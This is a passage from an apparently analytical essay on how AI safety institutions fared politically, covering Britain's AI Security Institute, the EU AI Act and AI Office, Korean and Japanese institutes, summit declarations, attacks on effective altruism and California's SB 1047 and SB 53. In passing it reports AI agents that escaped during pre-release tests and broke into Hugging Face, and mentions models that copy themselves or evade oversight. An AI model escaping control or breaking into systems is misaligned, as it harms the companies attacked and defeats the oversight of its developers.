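### Protected or narrowed?

The renaming narrowed the institute's remit a little, removing bias and adding crime. For ten days its published purpose did not mention loss of control, which Sunak had described as the most extreme danger. By the end of 2026 ministers were discussing loss of control more than they had when the name changed. This goes against the prediction that misuse would outlast loss of control on governments' agendas, although British ministers now describe loss of control as a threat to public safety and national security, and seldom mention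 extinction. Burnham told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom".

It is hard to show that the new name protected the institute. "Security" gave ministers a reason to fund it that did not depend on believing in a catastrophe, and may have spared them some mockery. But no minister is known to have wanted to close the institute under its old name, Kyle insisted that its work would not change, and the October 2026 funding followed incidents that would have worried any government. If the name was partly a gesture to Washington, it had little effect there, since the White House still held back the models in September 2026.

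Founding rhetoric alone cannot explain why the British institute fared differently from the American centre, since Sunak talked more openly about losing control of AI than Biden did. The difference was the attitude of the party that inherited each one. The Republicans had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, whereas Labour had complained, in effect, that Sunak's approach did not go far enough. The British institute therefore escaped most of the danger that Lewis found when founders lose power, since a successor who wanted more of the same policy had little reason to take revenge on it. Burnham made a point of crediting Sunak with founding the institute, and one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's AI adviser.

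National interest also played a part, though two cases, Britain and the United States, are too few to separate its effect from that of the party in power. Most of the companies the institute tests are American, so close scrutiny puts little burden on British industry and gives Britain influence it would otherwise lack. In the United States, the same scrutiny falls on companies the president wants to succeed.

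Party politics also explains the renamings of 2025 better than it explains the events of 2026, when each government was dealing with a body that its own party had already remade. Both governments moved AI testing closer to their leaders in 2026. Burnham published his institute's warning letter within a day of receiving it, while American officials told their centre to stop publishing its reviews. No law required Burnham to publish the letter, and a later prime minister could keep the next one private.

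## Are bodies with a basis in law more secure?

Unlike Britain, the European Union and South Korea have written their AI bodies into legislation, which offers some evidence of what a statute adds. Lewis found that American agencies created by statute closed at about half the rate of others. The AI bodies are too new to compare this way, since the oldest are three years old and none of the leading ones has closed. So far they differ mainly in their powers and in how easily a minister could change what they do.

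### How catastrophe became "systemic risk"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law. It sorted AI by use, so software for choosing job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out the following year. Legislators added those rules during 2023, the year of the extinction statement. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued that model developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect their own start-ups. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk".

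The legal definition, which appears alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, limits systemic risks to those arising specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

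The EU AI Act refers to the market because the Union passed it under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. The Union has no general power to protect humanity, and national security belongs to the member states, so legislators who feared a catastrophe had to address it through a law about trade.

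The Act still covers much of the original worry. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, a passage from the Act's preamble, lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Systemic risk" therefore includes the slow harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account as well as a sudden takeover. The preamble does not mention extinction. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". An official can therefore enforce these duties without taking a position on whether AI could end humanity.

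The Act also sets a numerical threshold for the "most powerful" models. Under the rules, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The Commission can change the figure if neither the European Parliament nor the member governments object, so the rule can be updated as the technology changes without a new law.

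Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act writes the uncertainty about these models into law, as a flexible and unclear category, rather than resolving it. This could make the rules more or less durable. Officials can stretch a flexible term to cover new dangers, such as AI agents that break into other companies' systems. But a less committed Commission could read it narrowly, and a company facing a fine could tell a court that it never knew what the term required.

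### What the AI Office can do

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate:

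- The Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.
- The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

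The American and British institutes can do none of these things. The European Commission prefers to begin with talks, even though it has these powers. Its paper *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, and officials expected these to continue or intensify after August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained its powers, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

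The July break-in at Hugging Face gave the Office a harder case, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called a first test of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the Office had sent requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Office sent them because OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered sufficient documents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Office was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

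Those investigations might fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But the preamble describes systemic risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model", which suggests that the Act could cover testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If the exemption applies, Europe's strongest AI law covers loss of control in a released product but not during pre-release testing, where it has happened. The same doubt affects the comparison with Britain, whose institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September. The AI Office could demand access to a model already on sale in Europe, but its right to see one before release is less certain.

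Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph's nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, within months of the law's duties taking effect, but it fined no one in the first year. It fined X €120 million two years after opening the case, and senior American officials denounced the fine.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so politicians who must also consider trade and diplomacy decide whether to fine an American company. They could enforce the Act slowly without repealing any of it. Outsiders have some ways to press them. A panel of 60 independent experts can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for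 whistleblowers at AI companies.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amending law to simplify the Act. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

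The amendments did not change the definition of systemic risk, the duties of developers of the largest models, or the Commission's powers to investigate and fine. The only change to the chapter on these duties concerns codes of practice, the voluntary documents that companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission will now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer give it formal legal approval.

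In other respects the AI Office gained authority, becoming the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can inspect a company's European premises and impose daily penalties for obstruction when supervising those systems, but not the models underneath.

When the Union came under pressure to relax its rules, it delayed those aimed at present harms and kept those aimed at catastrophe. Practical differences between the two sets of rules explain this more simply than the idea that fear of catastrophe protects a rule better. The high-risk duties would have fallen on a very large number of firms before the technical standards and many national authorities were ready. The duties for the largest models fell on a few companies and had already applied for a year. Most of those companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,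 had signed a code of practice explaining how to comply, although Meta had not. As Patashnik would predict, firms that had already paid to adapt had less reason to fight. The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

The Omnibus also shows the limit of legal protection. An EU statute is harder to change than a minister's announcement, since an amendment needs a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and the votes of governments representing most of the Union's population. Yet the Omnibus went through all these steps in about eight months.

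### Powers without enough people

About six months before the duties for the largest models began, the AI Office had around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act, according to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. He called for more than 200. The British institute already had more than 150. By mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

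Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a narrower count of 71 people in August across the two units that enforce the rules, one for compliance and one for the most advanced models. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. Even then, the units would fall short of the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation, cited by Christoph, of at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

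The Office's setup funding of €46.5 million was less than half of what the British institute started with, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* pointed out in 2025. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute that year. Britain has since awarded its institute another £360 million. The Omnibus requires the Union to give the Office "adequate resources" but names no sum and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. The American pandemic office also had a statute and a legal duty, but Congress never funded it properly.

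The European body therefore has a stronger legal basis but less money than the British one. A legal right to evaluate a model is of little use without people who know how to test it, and the Office has to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research centre, before any law mentioned it. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes out of 264, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Act took effect in January 2026. Article 12 defines the institute's purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI's dangers and maintaining trust in a society that uses AI. Under the article, its tasks include analysing risks, researching how to evaluate AI and cooperating with other countries.

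Article 12 gives the institute less protection than this suggests, because the science minister "may" operate it but doesn't have to. A minister could close it without breaking the law, though giving it a different job would mean working around the list of tasks. The Act also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the minister. The regulations set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and officials expected few models, if any, to meet it at first. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

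The Korean institute has survived a change of ruling party, which came when the liberal Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 after the conservative Yoon's removal. This was a mild test because Lee's party, which already controlled the assembly, had voted for the Act. Britain's Conservatives had likewise helped put the Climate Change Committee into law before they inherited it.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already set cyber security guidance. The agency has a basis in statute, but the institute does not, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not give it one, though it created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Three prime ministers have held office since the institute opened, and in December 2025 the government announced plans to double the institute's staff of about 30 and eventually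 approach the size of the British institute. All three prime ministers came from the Liberal Democratic Party, so the institute has never faced a successor with a reason to dislike it.

South Korea's AI safety institute has a legal basis and Japan's does not, but neither has faced a government that wanted to close it. The two cases therefore provide little evidence that a statute protects an institute from closure.

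### Summits from "safety" to "impact"

The summits that began at Bletchley Park are based on declarations that are not legally binding. Each host chose the theme, so the subject could change without a vote or a repeal.

| Summit | What the signatories wrote about catastrophic risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 (AI Safety Summit) | The most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
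| Seoul, May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit) | Severe risks could come from models that help make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU signed a general declaration; ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the statement on severe risks, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 (AI Action Summit) | Nothing on catastrophe; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain |
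| New Delhi, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit) | Nothing on catastrophe; a short passage on secure and trustworthy AI | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

The Seoul ministers made the most specific statement. They described loss of control in some detail, including models that copy themselves without permission, and promised to work out what level of such risks would be intolerable. They meant to report progress in Paris. But the French hosts were more interested in investment, jobs and the environment, and the Paris text only noted the earlier voluntary commitments.

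The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. Vance had come to argue against regulation, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. A year later both governments signed the New Delhi text, which dealt mainly with wider access to AI, skills and economic growth through voluntary schemes. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

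After Bletchley, the summit texts with the most signatures covered catastrophe least. This fits securitization theory's prediction that arrangements between rival powers stay modest. The summits have lasted, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027, but each host has been free to change the topic the founders chose.

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second full edition, which Bengio's team published just before the New Delhi summit, still covers loss of control. The scientists who write the report do not need every government to agree on the wording, which is probably one reason it has changed less than the summit declarations.

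### The network that changed its name

The international network of institutes also began at the Seoul summit, where ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco that November with a mission statement promising "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The United States was its first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's initial priorities as synthetic content, tests of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

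Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name, which drops "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK took the new role of coordinator, and its government described the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

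The official explanation for the network's new name, the pace of AI, leaves out the politics. The American and British members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, while those in Canada and Singapore had kept it. Finding a name acceptable to Washington probably mattered more than the pace of AI. No member is known to have objected, and all ten stayed.

The members' technical work continued. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the 2026 meeting in Seoul, which coincided with the network's first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests that match the question, make results comparable across laboratories, and draw out a model's best performance, since a poorly run test can make a dangerous model look harmless. It builds on a document from the American agency NIST. The members plan to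 work next on AI agents, the kind of system involved in the summer's break-ins.

The network survives because it asks little of its members and gives each of them something useful. It can't require a government to test a model or share its findings, and China has never been a member. Its work may become more important if the AI Office starts producing evidence about models that other countries can use, as Christoph hopes.

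### Does law predict survival better than framing?

Every body and arrangement compared here still exists, so neither legal form nor framing has yet predicted survival. Legal form is a better predictor of what happens to a mandate. Ministers changed the duties of the American and British institutes by announcement, and the network's members changed its name at a meeting. The American list of duties no longer includes loss of control, but the preamble to the European law still does, and removing it would take an amendment. Legal form also explains who can compel companies to act, but it explains funding poorly, as the British institute shows.

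The strongest objection is that whether a body gets a basis in law may depend on how the danger is framed. Legislators pass strong laws about dangers they already know how to regulate, so they may pass a statute if a danger is described as a faulty product but settle for a declaration if it is described as the end of humanity. Some of the protection that seems to come from the law would then come from the framing that made the law acceptable.

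Guo and Zhang offer some support for this. They argue that certification terms are prominent in European texts because each government turns an abstract threat into something its existing institutions can process. The Korean law also fits the pattern, since its full title pairs AI's development with trust. The bills that would put the American centre into law appeal to security and innovation, and even they deny it regulatory power.

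The history of the European rules for large models complicates this account. The Commission had its product safety framework by 2021 but had not applied it to those models. Rules for them came in 2023, when warnings of extinction were prominent, and survived opposition from the Union's three largest economies. These warnings may have helped to put the danger on the agenda, while the language of product safety gave it a legal form. ChatGPT's sudden popularity, copyright disputes and lobbying by European firms that wanted information about the models they were buying could also explain the timing.

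A politically acceptable frame is not enough to secure a basis in law. In Britain, Labour talks about AI in terms of security and crime, but it has not established the AI Security Institute in statute.

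## Has talk of extinction made AI safety partisan?

People who think existential framing harms institutions usually have American politics in mind. They argue that warnings of extinction tied AI safety to one small movement and its donors, gave opponents the insult "doomer", and gave the next government a reason to close or remake the institutions the warnings had helped to build. By September 2026, President Trump and several senior officials were attacking that movement by name. But politicians on the left and the right were also asking for stricter control of AI than Biden had ever attempted, which is hard to explain if AI safety had simply become one party's cause.

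### One movement and its donors

The movement is effective altruism, whose members use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started in 2009. Some members later concluded that preventing extinction was the best use of their money, for reasons close to Bostrom's calculation about future lives, and many went to work on AI safety.

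The movement's donors also put money into AI. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation also funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. *Time* found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, identifies as an effective altruist.

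All this makes a convenient target. The movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, and in a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70 per cent of members leaned left. A politician who wants to dismiss a warning of extinction can talk about the people who funded it instead of whether it is true. The word "doomer" also helps. It began as a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and opponents now use it for many people who just want tighter rules for AI companies.

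### From Vance's speech to Trump's "hoax"

Accounts of a backlash against AI safety usually begin with Vice President Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

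The speech is weaker evidence than people often suppose, because Vance attacked caution in general and barely mentioned extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented it as a complaint about regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it for that in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Three months later, Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. He evidently did not think the idea was ridiculous, because when asked whether the United States could pause development if that seemed to be happening, he said he didn't know, since China might not pause as well.

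David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, attacked the warnings themselves. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends rules to suit itself, through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The next month, Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Bankman-Fried.

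Donors can pay for think tanks, but it is less plausible that they persuaded the two-thirds of Americans who want more regulation, since most of those people have probably never heard of effective altruism.

The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026. After the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Amodei published a long essay about it. Trump responded on 14 September that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press report in The Daily News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking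 the panic. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the latest alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "future hypothetical people over the living". The second accusation is aimed at the premise of Bostrom's argument, which counts future lives as equal to present ones. Few voters hold that view, so a case for AI safety that openly depends on it is easy to caricature.

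These weeks are the best evidence for the backlash argument, since officials named the movement, its money and the rival party together. But nobody is known to have called for closing the government's testing centre in response. The hostility was directed at a company and a movement, and it did not stop the president from making an agreement with that company. Amodei signed the White House Accord with Trump five days after Curi and Caputo published their story.

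### The unrest at NIST in 2024

One dispute under Biden did involve an AI safety institution directly. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that some staff at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the American institute. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback and had founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. He had also publicly estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which most people died. According to VentureBeat's anonymous sources, staff feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

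Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety in April anyway. Ars Technica called him an "AI doomer" in its headline. No resignations became public, and the institute signed its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

The objectors were mostly worried about scientific standards. Leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee had raised similar concerns in December 2023, when they wrote to NIST to question the quality of AI safety research and the way the agency planned to fund it. One of them, the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, later became a strong supporter of the centre, and in 2026 was ready to vote for $100 million a year for it. The institute did lose some trust among scientists and legislators because of its association with one movement, but for professional reasons more than partisan ones.

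### Rival money in the 2026 elections

Election spending both for and against AI safety was bipartisan in 2026. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, each had a Republican arm and a Democratic arm. If AI safety had become a Democratic cause, one would expect money against it to go to Republicans and money for it to go to Democrats.

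The larger network, Leading the Future, was set up in August 2025 to support light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. Venture capital partners Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another leading donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports these details and puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

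The most expensive fight was within one party, in the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million spent on Bores, about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. (Stan's figures add up to about $23 million.) The industry's money may have hurt Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

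By the autumn the networks were avoiding close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and the observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". A third group, Guardrails Alliance, targeted both Democrats and Republicans for taking AI industry support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

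The two sides were fighting over rules. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry spent money to block state AI laws and punish the legislators behind them. Bores would probably have faced much the same advertisements if he had written the same law to protect consumers.

### Does the frame serve large companies?

Some academics who want more regulation share Sacks's suspicion about motives. They mainly criticize the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. Most extinction scenarios depend on such a system. *AGI: The Illusion That Distorts and Distracts Digital Governance* states the complaint in its title. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that exaggerated claims about AGI strengthen technology leaders and their investors, and that concern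 for the distant future draws attention away from bias, environmental damage and lost jobs.

One claim is that a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful. Another is that rules written for such a danger may be so costly that only the largest companies can follow them. A third is that politicians who are thinking about superintelligence have less time for what the companies are doing now.

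Andreessen made the second claim from the opposite side in 2023. He borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the AI companies were the bootleggers. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, he also equated critics who worry about safety or equality with Luddites and communists in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that year. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, pointed out that treating safety talk as a commercial tactic is "convenient" for people who want AI to develop faster.

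The companies' own conduct is the best evidence against Sacks's theory that they wanted the rules for profit. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the 2024 California bill that came closest to turning fears of catastrophe into law. In September 2026, Trump mockingly asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Though he didn't intend it, his question also casts doubt on Sacks's theory. Anthropic fits the theory better than the others, since it has supported some rules that its smaller competitors might find harder to meet, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology would support the same rules.

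*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) offers a more careful version of the criticism, treating the AGI story as a structural feature of the industry rather than a communication strategy. On that view, nobody needs to be lying, and making companies describe the risks differently would not solve the problem. This explanation is more plausible than a conspiracy but much harder to test.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, at least among ordinary readers. Whether a warning benefits a company doesn't determine whether it is true. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not AGI, so a sceptic can accept that the break-in happened and still call AGI a myth. But the break-in makes it harder to dismiss every fear of losing control of AI.

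### Alarm in both parties

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the list of traits would criminalise AI already in use. The magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

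The bill's two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are both on the left, so it does not show agreement between the parties. But they are far removed from Silicon Valley philanthropy, and their support shows that extinction warnings have spread well beyond the movement that started them. The bill also shows that existential framing can lead to demand for a permanent department with legal powers, far more than the founders of 2023 asked for.

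Republicans have also made serious proposals. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control. A month later Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators were more worried about children, artists and states' rights than about extinction, but the vote shows that Republicans in Congress did not automatically follow the administration's allies. Among voters, majorities of both parties want more regulation.

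The Fortune journalists Nolan and Forlini report that some people feared the campaign against effective altruism would destroy this common ground. They also cite a Politico poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Dislike of effective altruism also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy".

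Trump's own tone changed within eight weeks. On CBS's *60 Minutes*, shortly after the midterm elections, he said that AI's risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that rules did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

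Trump then said that his government would oppose regulation, but reports differ on which kind. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on the White House press pool, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) give the phrase as "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives it as "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only international rules, while opposing "robust" regulation would seem to rule out strong domestic ones too.

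Trump's position on binding rules probably changed less than his language. In September he denied that AI would take over the world, and he has not withdrawn that. In November he acknowledged less extreme dangers, which is consistent with the denial. Several pressures could explain the change of tone, including the summer's incidents and his party's midterm losses.

Trump's behaviour also weakens the prediction, drawn from Wæver's account of failed security claims, that politicians who reject a warning will punish the institutions linked to it. Within three weeks of calling the danger a hoax, he signed the Accord and set up a task force. This does not refute the prediction, because he gave the testing centre no new powers.

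### California's two bills

California comes closest to offering a comparison between two framings of similar legislation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The same party was in power both times, and the bills covered much of the same subject.

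| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting with little oversight | "Catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control |
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
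| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut a model down fully, hire outside auditors every year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeated violations | $1 million per violation |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta resisted less; some trade groups opposed it |

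Critics of SB 1047 objected to its framing. Lofgren wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Twelve days before vetoing the bill, Newsom contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones at a technology conference and said he could not solve for everything. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so opponents could easily connect the bill with the center's extinction statement.

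Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. He argued that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. This may have been tact, but it suggests he did not think the danger was imaginary.

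SB 53 is, if anything, more explicit about extreme risks than SB 1047 was, which suggests that the framing did not sink the earlier bill. SB 53 uses the word "catastrophic" and lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a danger in its own right. Its duties are lighter, though. SB 1047 could have made developers answer in court for failing to take reasonable care, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish safety plans and follow them, which several companies were already doing under their own policies.

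Other things also changed that year. After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and Wiener built SB 53 around its report. Many large developers had signed the EU's code of practice, which already required similar documents. Trump had returned to office and Congress had passed no AI law, so a Democratic governor had more reason to act alone.

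The two bills therefore differ in their sponsors, penalties, timing and expert backing as well as in how people talked about them. Nobody can tell from one pair how much each difference mattered, but the companies complained about liability and audits, so the bills' requirements are a more likely explanation than their framing. A cleaner test would compare two bills with the same duties, one presented as protection against extinction and the other as product safety. Politicians rarely write such pairs because the way they describe a bill affects which duties look reasonable.

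California's experience is also weak evidence about partisanship, because Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship throughout. SB 1047 divided the party, and much of the fiercest opposition came from Democrats, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

### Disliking the frame and disliking the rules

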